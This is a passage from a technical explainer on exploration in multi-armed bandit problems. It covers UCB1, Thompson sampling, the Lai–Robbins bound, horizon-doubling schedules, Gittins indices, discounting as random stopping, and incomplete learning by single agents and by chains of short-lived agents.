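$$R(T)\le\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a\Delta_a,$$

and it holds after any number of trials, which makes UCB1 an anytime policy.

The guarantee is loose. For arms that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the bound on regret is about 370 after a million trials, and for runs shorter than about 570 trials it exceeds the regret of playing the worse arm every time. In practice, the agent does much better. If both averages stayed exactly at the true means, the two arms' scores would be equal when the agent had played the worse arm about 22 times in 100 trials, 77 in 1,000, 156 in 10,000 and 297 in a million. The regret after a million trials would then be about 89.

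UCB1 keeps returning to the worse arm because an arm's bonus rises while the agent isn't playing it. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) contrasts this with a version of UCB for known horizons, which replaces $t$ with the fixed number $T$, so that an arm's score stays the same until the agent plays it again. The returns under UCB1 are too rare to protect an agent whose arms change over time. The paper constructs cases in which one change in the arms makes regret grow in proportion to the length of the run under either version.

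A cruder way to keep exploring is to play a random arm with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise play the arm with the best average. With a constant $\varepsilon$, regret grows in proportion to the number of trials because the agent never explores less. Auer and his co-authors showed that lowering $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/t$ makes regret logarithmic, but the agent must know a lower bound on the gap between the two best arms to set the rate. They compared the rules on seven sets of success-or-failure arms, with 100,000 plays in each run. A well-tuned $\varepsilon$ rule was almost always the best, but no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven sets, and performance dropped quickly when $\varepsilon$ was badly tuned. A variant of UCB1 that also estimates how much each arm's rewards vary did about as well in most cases without tuning, although they did not prove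 a regret bound for it.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling reaches a similar balance through random choice. The agent keeps a posterior for each arm's mean. On every trial it draws one value from each posterior, plays the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's posterior with the result. The rule needs a prior, but a uniform one is enough. Its regret guarantees hold for each fixed set of arms rather than on average over the prior.

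Suppose machine A pays with a known probability of 0.6 and machine B is untried. A draw from B's uniform prior is above 0.6 with probability 0.4, so the agent tries B on the first trial with that probability. The probability rises to 0.64 if B's first trial succeeds and falls to 0.16 if it fails. A second failure in a row lowers it to 0.064. It never reaches zero, so the agent eventually tries B again even after a bad start, though the average wait grows with each failure.

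The agent's choice depends only on its current posteriors, so the rule works for a run of any length. This is a drawback late in a short run. If B has failed once and only one trial is left, the agent still plays B with probability 0.16, although the result can't inform any later choice. This lowers its expected reward by 0.043 compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for a known horizon, which would play A.

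Thompson published the rule in 1933 without any performance guarantee. According to *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), a thesis on bandit problems, researchers proved guarantees only recently, and these are generally slightly weaker than those for UCB, though Thompson sampling often performs better in experiments.

### Why exploration becomes rarer but never stops

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on how much a good policy must explore. The bound covers only policies that Kaufmann and Garivier call uniformly efficient, meaning that their regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every bandit in the class under study. Without this condition the bound would not hold, since a policy that always plays the first arm has no regret when that arm is the best.

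For a uniformly efficient policy and any arm $a$ that is worse than the best,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\log T}\ge\frac{1}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

The quantity $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much evidence one play of the arm provides, on average, against the possibility that the arm is as good as the best. For success-or-failure rewards it is

$$d(x,y)=x\log\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

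With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, $d$ is 0.311. In the long run, the agent must play the worse arm about $3.2\log T$ times, which is 22 times for a thousand trials and 44 for a million. Each tenfold increase in trials adds only about seven plays. These figures describe the growth rate for long runs and are not a strict minimum for a particular $T$. Garivier and his co-authors note that in runs of moderate length, some policies have lower regret than the formula suggests.

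The proof compares the real bandit with an imaginary one in which arm $a$ is slightly better than the best arm and every other arm is unchanged. A uniformly efficient policy must play arm $a$ rarely in the real case and almost always in the imaginary one. It is therefore nearly certain to play arm $a$ on fewer than half the trials in the real case, but the probability that it does so in the imaginary case must be close to $1/T$. To tell the two cases apart with so small a risk of error, the agent needs about $\log T$ of evidence. Each play of arm $a$ provides $d$ on average, and the other arms provide none because they behave identically in both cases.

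Since $\log T$ has no upper limit, an anytime policy with this efficiency can never stop exploring. If it permanently dropped an arm after a certain number of trials, there would be a fixed chance that it had dropped the best one, and the expected loss would grow with every later trial. But exploration can become very rare. If an agent matched the bound throughout an endless run with two arms whose means were 0.9 and 0.6, it would play the worse arm about once in 300 trials around trial 1,000 and about once in 300,000 around trial 1,000,000. An agent that knows its horizon can do all its exploring at the start, as explore-then-commit does, if it explores more when the horizon is longer.

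### What a separate test costs

Two-armed bandits with normal rewards allow a precise comparison between policies with a separate test and policies that explore throughout. Garivier and his co-authors proved that, in long runs, the lowest achievable regret is $(\log T)/\Delta$ multiplied by the following constants:

| | Test of fixed length | Test that ends when the data allow | No separate test |
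|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | No fixed length works | 4 | 2 |

Even the best separate test doubles the regret, whether or not the agent knows the gap. The reasoning follows the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. When rewards are normal with variance 1, one play of an arm provides evidence of $\delta^2/2$ against the possibility that its mean is $\delta$ away from the true value. An agent that mixes exploration with exploitation plays the better arm most of the time and so learns its mean almost exactly. To be sure that the other arm is worse, it only has to rule out that arm's mean being $\Delta$ higher than its true value. Each play of the worse arm provides evidence of $\Delta^2/2$, so the agent needs $2\log T/\Delta^2$ such plays, and each adds $\Delta$ to the regret.

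During a separate test, the agent's estimates of the two means are equally imprecise. It has to rule out the possibility that the mean of the arm that looks better is $\Delta/2$ lower than it appears and the other mean is $\Delta/2$ higher, which would be enough to reverse their order. One play of each arm provides evidence of only $\Delta^2/4$ against this, so the agent must play the worse arm $4\log T/\Delta^2$ times. After it commits, it sees many more rewards from its chosen arm, but the rule does not allow it to switch back even if they are lower than expected.

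The proof assumes that the agent alternates evenly between the arms during the test. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the bounds and explains why they need such a restriction. If the agent could sample freely, a UCB policy would count as a test that never ends, and policies with a separate test would no longer be a distinct class. The penalty shrinks when there are many arms. For ten arms, nine of them equally poor, Garivier and his co-authors give a rule with a separate test whose regret in long runs is at most a third above the Lai–Robbins bound.

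In short runs, a separate test can be the better choice. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, the rule that ended its test when the data allowed did very well until $T\Delta^2$ was much larger than 10, which corresponds to runs much longer than 250 trials. In long runs, adding a second test is enough to remove the penalty. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) describes a rule that explores and commits twice and achieves the optimal constant.

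### Guessing the horizon and doubling the guess

The doubling trick lets an agent use a rule designed for a known horizon without knowing how long its run will be. The agent guesses a horizon and runs the rule. If the run continues beyond the guess, the agent discards everything it has learnt and starts again with a guess twice as large. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) traces the trick to work from 1995 and analyses which guarantees it preserves.

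The answer depends on how the guarantee grows with $T$. Logarithmic bounds have the gap in the denominator, so they become useless when two arms are nearly equal. An alternative is to bound the regret for the worst possible set of arms at a given horizon. A very small gap causes little regret because the arms are nearly equally good, and a large gap is easy to detect. For two arms, the worst gap is in between, of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and leads to regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. For $K$ arms with success-or-failure rewards, no policy can guarantee regret below $\sqrt{KT}/20$.

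Suppose that a rule guarantees regret of at most $c\sqrt{T}$ when it knows $T$, and that the agent runs it in phases of 1, 2, 4, ..., $2^k$ trials. The phases before the last take up $2^k-1$ trials, so a run that reaches the last phase has $T\ge 2^k$. Counting the last phase in full, even if the run ends early in it, gives

$$R(T)\le c\sum_{i=0}^{k}\sqrt{2^i}\le\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\,c\sqrt{2^k}\le 3.41\,c\sqrt{T}.$$

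The regret bound is therefore 3.41 times as high as with a known horizon. If the run ends exactly when a phase does, the factor is about 2.41. Multiplying the guess by 2.62 each time instead of 2 lowers the worst-case factor to 3.33, the lowest that Besson and Kaufmann's bound allows. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies the doubling trick to a rule whose regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, for which the factor is 2.71. This factor is lower because the last phase accounts for more of the total when regret grows faster.

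Logarithmic regret does not survive doubling. The agent goes through about $\log_2 T$ phases, and in each it pays for its exploration again from the beginning. If the regret with a known horizon is $c\log T$, the sum over the phases is about

$$\frac{c\,(\log T)^2}{2\log 2},$$

which is ten times as much after a million trials, and the ratio keeps rising. Besson and Kaufmann proved that no schedule that multiplies the guess by a constant can avoid this.

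A schedule that squares the guess preserves logarithmic regret. Starting from 200, the guesses are 200, 40,000 and 1.6 billion. The logarithm of the guess doubles each time, so the regret bounds for all the earlier phases add up to no more than the bound for the last one. The last guess can be as large as $T^2$, whose logarithm is $2\log T$, so the total is at most four times the known-horizon bound. The same argument fails for square-root regret, because the square root of $T^2$ is $T$. Besson and Kaufmann suspected that faster schedules might preserve square-root bounds, but in 2018 they had only partial results.

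They also simulated the schedules with nine arms and 45,678 trials, averaging over 1,000 runs. One of the two rules they tested was an approximation of Lattimore's finite-horizon index. Doubling the guess led to high regret because the agent restarted often in the early trials, while squaring it gave reasonable results, with restarts only at trials 200 and 40,000. Before the second restart, the best schedule could match the rule that knew the true horizon. For rules in which $T$ is only a number in a formula, the agent can keep its data when it raises the guess instead of restarting. This worked better in the simulations, although Besson and Kaufmann could not prove a bound for it.

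### The price of not knowing when the run will end

Restarting throws away data, so a factor of 3.41 overstates how much regret increases only because the horizon is unknown. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, found the exact increase for a related problem. On each step, an algorithm divides its weight between two experts, and an opponent who knows the algorithm assigns each expert a loss between 0 and 1. The algorithm then sees both losses, so it doesn't need to explore, which is the main difference from a bandit problem. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the better expert.

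For a known and large $T$, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}}\approx0.399\sqrt{T}.$$

This result goes back to Cover in 1967, and *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a fast algorithm whose regret is within 1.3 of the optimum for every $T$. If the opponent can end the game at any time, the best possible guarantee is a regret of at most $0.653\sqrt{t}$ at every step $t$. Not knowing the horizon therefore raises the worst-case regret by about 64%. After 10,000 steps, the guarantee is 40 with a known horizon and 65 without one, while applying the doubling trick to the known-horizon algorithm would give 136.

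Not knowing the horizon is a disadvantage even without exploration, because any step could be the last. An anytime algorithm therefore has to keep its regret low at every step, while an algorithm that knows the horizon has to keep it low only at the end. Ignoring regret during a warm-up period would not help, because Harvey and colleagues proved that the opponent can force the same regret later. They conjecture that the disadvantage almost disappears with a large number of experts.

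In ordinary bandit problems, rules that don't know the horizon can do almost as well in long runs as rules that do. The Lai–Robbins bound applies to both kinds, and Thompson sampling and a refined form of UCB, called kl-UCB, match its constant for success-or-failure rewards without using $T$. Worst-case guarantees need not be much weaker either. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, careful tuning of the exploration bonuses makes UCB-style rules anytime and also removes an extra logarithmic factor from their regret bounds.

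Zhou and colleagues tested their optimistic greedy rule in 24 simulated settings at practical run lengths. The version that knows the horizon had 13.5% less regret on average than the strongest competing method, and an anytime version, which does not know the horizon, had 10.2% less. These averages suggest that not knowing the horizon raises the rule's regret by roughly 4%. Several of the competing methods also knew the horizon and still did worse, so they attribute the improvement mainly to how their rule sets its starting scores.

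Knowledge of the horizon matters much more when an arm improves with use, as a skill does with practice. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) has an example with two arms and no randomness. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1. Arm 2 gives 0.01 on its first play, 0.02 on its second, and so on. Over 100 trials, the best plan is to play only arm 1, for a total of 100. Over 300 trials, the best plan is to play only arm 2, for a total of about 450. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of these runs it is in. If it has played arm 1 fewer than 50 times by trial 100 and the run ends there, it has collected at most about 63. If it has played arm 1 at least 50 times by then and the run continues to trial 300, it can collect at most about 364. Either way it loses a substantial fraction of the best total, and rescaling the example gives the same fractional loss for runs of any length. Regret must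 therefore grow in proportion to $T$ under any policy that doesn't know the horizon.

Not knowing the horizon seems to be less of a problem if the agent only has to collect a certain fraction of the best arm's total. *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (2026) studies $k$ improving arms by this standard and finds that phases of doubling length work with an unknown horizon, as long as the run is longer than the first phase. In a shorter run, the agent may spend every trial sampling arms and never commit to one.

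### When only the final choice counts

In best-arm identification, rewards during the test don't count, so the agent has nothing to exploit. Kaufmann and Garivier distinguish two forms of the problem. With a fixed budget, the agent knows how many trials it has and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong final choice. With fixed confidence, it must keep that probability below a chosen level $\delta$ and tries to stop as early as it can.

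The difference is easiest to see with two normal arms of variance 1, for which dividing the trials equally is the best way to explore. With a budget of 1,000 trials, the probability of a wrong choice is 0.08% if the gap is 0.2 and 21% if the gap is 0.05. The agent knows in advance what the test will cost but not how reliable the answer will be. With fixed confidence, it knows how reliable the answer will be but not what the test will cost. For small $\delta$, the best achievable expected number of trials is about

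$$\frac{8}{\Delta^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

For an error probability of 1%, this means about 920 trials if the gap is 0.2 and about 14,700 if it is 0.05.

A policy that keeps regret low is poorly suited to either task because it rarely plays the arms it needs to measure. In the idealised UCB1 calculation with means of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent plays the worse arm only 156 times in 10,000 trials. The standard error of its estimate of the difference between the arms is then about five times what it would be after 5,000 plays of each. The index policy in Villar's simulated clinical trial had the same weakness.

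The regret of explore-then-commit when the gap is unknown also follows from the fixed-confidence formula. Committing to the wrong arm can produce regret of up to $\Delta T$, so the agent needs an error probability of about $1/T$. Its test then takes $8\log T/\Delta^2$ trials. Half of them are on the worse arm, and each of those adds $\Delta$ to the regret, for a total of $4\log T/\Delta$. This is twice the regret that an agent without a separate test must incur.

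An identification test can also end without warning, for example when the money runs out, and the agent must then name its best arm at once. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) proposes Almost Tracking, a rule for this case that does not use the budget. Its worst-case probability of error falls at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. In tests on synthetic data and two real datasets, including the MovieLens film ratings, it outperformed established methods that knew the budget in advance.

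## Endless problems with discounting or random stopping

An agent with an endless run has no last trial from which to work backward. Discounting makes the problem solvable all the same, because it keeps the total finite. If no reward is above 1, the discounted total cannot exceed

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

so every policy has a finite value and the agent can compare one with another. A finite calculation also comes as close to the exact answer as the agent likes. Ignoring all rewards after trial $n$ changes the value of a policy by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than 0.0003 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $n=100$.

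The recursion for a known horizon kept count of the trials left. With discounting the count disappears:

$$V(b)=\max_a\left\{\bar\mu_a(b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(b')\right]\right\}.$$

The best choice now depends only on the posterior $b$.

The discount factor determines how much exploration is worthwhile. The first $n$ trials carry a share $1-\gamma^n$ of the total weight. This share reaches 99% after 44 trials for $\gamma=0.9$ and after 459 for $\gamma=0.99$. The effective horizon has the same role as the remaining horizon in a finite run, but it does not shrink as trials pass.

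### Discounting as a chance of stopping

An agent that does not discount at all can face exactly the same problem. Suppose its run continues after each trial with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends, whatever the agent has chosen or seen. Let $N$ be the number of trials in the run. The run reaches trial $t$ only if it has continued $t-1$ times, so $P(N\ge t)=\gamma^{t-1}$. Whether it gets that far is independent of the reward the agent would collect there, and the expected total is therefore

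$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}X_t\right]=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}P(N\ge t)\,\mathbb{E}[X_t]=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[X_t].$$

For every policy, the plain total over a run of random length equals the discounted total over an endless run, so the same policy is best for both.

The random run lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ trials on average, or 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, although half of all such runs end within 69 trials. The expected number of trials still to come is the same however long the run has already lasted, so if the agent stops exploring, it must be because of the evidence about the arms.

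The proof covers only expected totals. The actual total of a random run varies with its length as well as with the rewards, so an agent that disliked risk might treat the two problems differently. The proof also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect the chance of stopping. If a failed trial made the run more likely to end, for example, trying an uncertain arm would add a risk of ending the run early, which a fixed $\gamma$ leaves out.

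### The sure payment that an arm is worth

Suppose the agent has one unknown arm and can instead take a sure payment $\lambda$ on any trial. The agent learns nothing from taking the payment, so if it takes it once, it may as well retire and take it on every later trial. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning* (2021) states the problem as a choice between continuing with a project and retiring with a lump sum $M$, which here is $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted value of receiving $\lambda$ forever.

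If the agent plays the arm $\tau$ times and then retires, it gains or loses $X_t-\lambda$ on each play compared with taking the payment from the start. Trying the arm is worthwhile if some stopping rule makes the expected discounted sum of these differences positive. The Gittins index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent:

$$G(b)=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^{t-1}X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^{t-1}\right]}.$$

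The numerator is the discounted reward from the arm and the denominator is the discounted number of plays. The index is therefore the highest average reward per play that the agent can expect by choosing well when to stop. The finite-horizon index is the same kind of break-even price, but with a limit on the number of plays instead of discount weights.

In the two-machine example, machine A is the sure payment of 0.6, and the agent should try machine B if B's index is higher. A simple stopping rule is to play B until it first fails. Extending the earlier calculation for this rule to an endless discounted run gives an average reward per play of

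$$\frac{1}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\ln(1-\gamma)}.$$

This reaches 0.6 when $\gamma$ is about 0.708. The agent can do better by not always stopping at the first failure. After two successes and one failure, its estimate for B is exactly 0.6, so another play gives up no expected reward and may show that B is worth keeping. With the best stopping rule, B's index reaches 0.6 when $\gamma$ is about 0.684, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.68 plays A forever, while one with 0.69 starts with B.

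A discount factor of 0.684 corresponds to a random run of 3.2 trials on average, while a run of fixed length needed four trials. The average can be a little lower because about a fifth of these random runs last five trials or more, and a good machine is worth most in long runs.

More patient agents value an untried machine more highly:

| Discount factor | Average length of the random run | Trials carrying 99% of the weight | Index of untried B | Failures at the start before the agent drops B |
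|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 0.559 | never tries B |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.703 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 90 | 0.761 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.870 | 2 |

With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent would try B first even if A paid 0.86 and B's expected payoff were only 0.5. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, for normal distributions, the Gittins index approaches an upper quantile of the agent's probability distribution for the arm's mean as the discount factor approaches 1. A very patient agent therefore ranks arms much as UCB does.

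### Why the agent can treat the arms separately

Gittins's theorem extends this from one unknown arm to any number. The agent computes an index for each arm as if the only options were that arm and a sure payment, then plays the arm with the highest index. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, call the theorem "perhaps, the single most powerful result" on bandit problems. The theorem holds when the arms are independent, discounting is geometric and the number of trials is unlimited.

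Richard Weber gave a proof in 1992 that needs very little algebra. In it, the owner of the arms charges the agent for each play. Each arm's charge starts at its index, the price at which the agent can just break even. When bad results push the index below the charge, the owner lowers the charge to the new index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue. When good results raise the index, the charge stays the same. The agent can't expect a profit, whatever order it plays the arms in, so its expected discounted rewards are no higher than the expected discounted charges it pays.

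The charges on an arm never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results. Because early payments carry more weight, an agent pays the largest discounted total by always playing the arm with the highest current charge. This agent also breaks even exactly, because it leaves an arm only when the charge has just fallen to the index. Its expected rewards therefore equal the most that any policy could pay in charges, and no policy can earn more. The arm with the highest charge also has the highest index at that moment, so this agent is following the index policy.

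Geometric discounting keeps the charges fair when the agent sets an arm aside. A delay of one trial multiplies all the arm's later rewards and charges by $\gamma$, so the break-even price stays the same. With a fixed horizon, each trial the agent spends on something else leaves one fewer trial on which it could use the arm, so the arm's break-even price falls.

Independence matters because the owner must be able to set each arm's charge from that arm's results alone. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, describe a manager who hires teams of candidates on probation. Each possible team is an arm, and teams that share a member are not independent, so the theorem does not apply. They say such problems are practically impossible to solve exactly except in very special cases.

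When the conditions hold, treating each arm separately greatly reduces the computation. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first 459 trials carry 99% of the weight. Over those trials, a single success-or-failure arm has about 106,000 possible records, compared with 1.9 billion for two arms together. If all the arms start with the same prior, one table of indices works for every arm and every trial.

### A quick test for when to explore

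Computing an index still means solving a stopping problem. Dimitrakakis (2006), in *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds*, derived conditions that an agent can check with a single inequality. Let $m$ be the mean of the arm that currently looks best, and let $p$ be the probability that another arm's mean is higher by at least some margin $\delta>0$. The agent should try the other arm if the relevant condition holds for some $\delta$:

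| Run | Condition for exploring | Two-machine example | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, with $N$ trials after this one | $N\delta p>m-(m+\delta)p$ | 12 trials in all | 4 trials in all |
| Endless, with discount factor $\gamma$ | $\gamma>\dfrac{m-(m+\delta)p}{(1-p)m}$ | $\gamma$ above 0.915 | $\gamma$ above 0.684 |

Replacing $N$ with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in the condition for a fixed run gives the condition for an endless one. If the run stops at random, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the average number of trials remaining after the present one.

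Both conditions rest on the same assumptions. Expected rewards must have a known lower limit, which Dimitrakakis sets at zero. Without one, he notes, exploratory actions would be too risky. The agent makes one exploratory trial and learns from it whether the other arm is better by at least $\delta$. If so, it keeps that arm, and otherwise it returns to the first. The calculation values a better arm at only $m+\delta$, however good it is, and counts the exploratory trial as worth nothing if the arm is not better by that margin.

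In the example, $m$ is 0.6 and $p$ is $0.4-\delta$. The condition is easiest to satisfy at a margin of about 0.175, where $p$ is 0.225. The first try of B then counts as 0.175 instead of its true value of 0.5, so trying it appears to lose 0.425, more than four times the true loss of 0.1. The gain on each later trial counts as 0.039, about half of what an agent that knew B exactly would gain. Dividing 0.425 by 0.039 gives 10.8, so the agent needs eleven trials after the first.

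Assuming that one trial settles the matter has the opposite effect, because it makes exploring look quicker than it is. In this example, the pessimistic assumptions easily outweigh this effect. But if all the plausible values for B were close to 0.6, a single result would reveal almost nothing, and the test could lead to exploring too soon.

Dimitrakakis also gives a simpler version that sets $p$ to one half. This version doesn't help with the two machines because B has only a 40% chance of being better. He tested a randomised form of the discounted rule on problems with 16 and 128 success-or-failure arms, averaging over 1,000 runs. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.99 improved the agent's long-run performance relative to its early performance.

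### Settling on the worse arm for good

An optimal discounted agent can give up on the best arm and never return to it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how demand responds to price, and shows that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn which price is best. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) traces the same result to discounting in a general bandit model where the Gittins index gives the optimal policy.

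The two machines show how it happens. An agent with $\gamma$ just above 0.684 tries B, and if B fails, it plays A from then on. The probability that B is the better machine and fails on its first try is

$$\int_{0.6}^{1}(1-p)\,dp=0.08.$$

The agent also drops B after a success followed by a failure, which adds another 0.059. B initially had a 40% chance of being better, so the agent abandons it within two tries in more than a third of the cases in which it is better.

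Greater patience makes the mistake less likely without ruling it out. After $f$ failures and no successes, an agent that could learn B's true value at once would expect to gain $0.4^{f+2}/(f+2)$ on each later trial. Another try of B can therefore be worthwhile only if

$$0.6-\frac{1}{f+2}\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{0.4^{f+2}}{f+2}.$$

The left side is the reward the agent gives up by trying B again. It grows with each failure, while the right side shrinks by more than half. For $\gamma=0.999999$, or an average run of a million trials, the inequality fails at $f=11$, so even this agent abandons B after at most eleven initial failures. The chance that B is the better machine and begins so badly is about 1.4 in a million.

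Once the agent drops the better arm, it loses the same expected amount on every later trial. Francetich and Kreps point out that the optimal policy has infinite undiscounted regret over an endless run, because even a tiny chance of a permanent loss adds up without limit. They also prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the agent's average discounted reward per trial approaches what it would get if it knew the truth from the start. The chance of a mistake shrinks faster than the added weight on distant trials increases the resulting loss.

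The result extends beyond bandits with a few arms. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) considered an agent that discounts future rewards and controls a process whose parameters it does not know. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Learning everything is optimal only in some cases.

By the agent's own standard, this problem counts very little against discounting, since the agent could avoid it and lose almost no discounted reward. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) showed that for any margin, however small, there is a policy within that margin of the optimum that lets the agent learn whatever the data can reveal. Other policies within the same margin behave very differently in the long run. In the example, an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ could return to B on trials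 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. This would give it infinitely many more results from B, so it would eventually know whether B was better. The tests would lower its discounted total, which is at least 60, by less than 0.0001. Discounting therefore gives almost the same value to an agent that eventually finds the better machine and one that never does, because their results differ only on trials that carry almost no weight.

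### A chain of short-lived agents

Many learners get only a few trials each but pass on what they find. A person may use a product a few times, leave a review and move on, and later users start from the accumulated reviews. This record can grow forever even though no single user has much reason to add to it.

In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) analysed such a chain with two arms, success-or-failure rewards and a prior shared by all agents. Each agent sees the complete record and controls $m$ trials, with $m$ at least 2. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its own trials and ignores everyone who comes after. The agent can skip a trial, and playing an arm subtracts a small amount from its reward, which excludes agents that explore when they have nothing to gain. One intended application is a population of users who try different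 ways of prompting an AI system and share their experiences.

An agent with a single trial would always be greedy, and earlier work had shown that chains of greedy agents can get stuck. An agent with several trials has some reason to explore for its own benefit. Even so, Banihashem and colleagues proved that for any fixed number $m$ of trials per agent, the agents will, with positive probability, stop playing the better arm after a limited number of plays, however many agents there are. Regret averaged over the prior therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents. The theorem covers success-or-failure arms with independent Beta priors and different prior means, if the cost of playing is small enough.

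In the proof, the arm that starts with the lower estimate may fail in each of its first few trials, even if it is really the better arm. Its estimate can then be so low that $m-1$ successes in a row would not lift it above the other arm's. No agent has enough trials to make another test worthwhile, so the estimate stays the same and the next agent faces the same situation. The other arm only has to perform steadily enough that its own estimate never falls far. With longer episodes, the early results have to be worse for this to happen, and the lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with $m$ but never reaches zero.

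The result also holds if an agent cares only about its best reward rather than the sum, like someone who generates several images and keeps one, or only about its worst. But it does not hold for some problems. For example, if each arm always gives the same unknown reward, and each agent has two trials and cares only about the better result, the first agent tries both arms and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

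A chain of agents with the two machines from the running example behaves in a similar way. If each agent has three trials, none of them tries B, because exploring requires at least four. If each has four, the first agent tries B, but if it fails once, neither that agent nor any of its successors tries B again. Twenty-five such agents have 100 trials between them, yet a single agent with all 100 would return to B after a first failure, because it would have enough trials left to benefit. Exploration depends on how many later rewards the person or system making the choice cares about, and a long shared record doesn't make up for caring about only a few.

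Incomplete learning by a single discounted agent is the same phenomenon. Suppose that each agent's run continues after every trial with probability $\gamma$, and that a successor inherits the record when it ends. Each agent then faces the discounted problem, in which the best choice depends only on the current posterior, so the chain makes exactly the choices that one discounted agent would make over an endless run. An agent with $\gamma=0.95$ explores as if someone else would collect the rewards after about 20 more trials.

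### Where the discount factor comes from

A common objection to discounting is that people choose the discount factor for mathematical convenience. Dimitrakakis introduces discount weights as a "convenient way" to express a preference between short-term and long-term rewards. Yet in the example, raising $\gamma$ from 0.68 to 0.69 changes whether the agent ever tries B. If the designer picked the number so that the sum would converge, it seems odd to call the resulting behaviour optimal, particularly when it includes abandoning the better arm for good.

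The criterion also affects which policies look good. Francetich and Kreps note that economists usually maximise discounted reward, while computer scientists usually minimise undiscounted regret. Thompson sampling and UCB do well on regret because they eventually find the best arm, or nearly always do. In simulations of the problem of choosing teams or sets of tools, Francetich and Kreps found that both could do worse than other rules of thumb once rewards were discounted, because they gave up too much reward in the early trials while looking for the best option.

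Random stopping partly answers the objection. If each trial has a 5% chance of being the last, $\gamma=0.95$ is the probability that another trial follows, not a preference for earlier rewards. The agent can estimate $\gamma$ from earlier runs of the same kind. If they lasted 20 trials on average, the estimate is $1-1/20$. Dropping B under these conditions is not short-sighted, because the distant trials on which a better machine would have paid off will probably never take place.

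Interest rates could also provide a discount factor, but they apply to time, not to trials. At 5% a year, an agent with one trial a year has a discount factor of 0.952 per trial, which is equivalent to random stopping after an average of 21 trials. An agent with one trial a day has a factor of 0.99987, equivalent to an average of about 7,500 trials, so it should explore far more.

The stopping interpretation justifies a constant discount factor only if the chance of stopping is constant and known. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of its run continuing after each trial is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99. Before the first trial, its probability of getting a second is 0.745. If the run reaches trial 5, the higher figure is much more plausible, and the probability of a further trial is 0.96. By trial 10 it is 0.989. The agent should therefore become more willing to explore the longer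 the run lasts, which is the reverse of what happens with a known horizon. The weights on future trials are no longer geometric, so Gittins's theorem does not apply, and the agent has to account for its uncertainty about both the run's length and the arms.

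## Why endless problems without discounting have no agreed optimum

Discounting makes an endless problem solvable by giving distant trials almost no weight. But an agent may have no reason to discount if its run has no chance of stopping and a reward on trial one million matters as much to it as a reward on trial one. Such an agent needs another way to compare endless streams of rewards. Researchers have proposed several criteria, but a great many policies tie for best under some of them, and there may be no best policy under others.

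### Totals and averages

In an endless run, the expected total number of successes may not identify a best strategy, although it is the obvious quantity to maximize. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) points out that this total may be infinite for every strategy, which would make the decision problem trivial.

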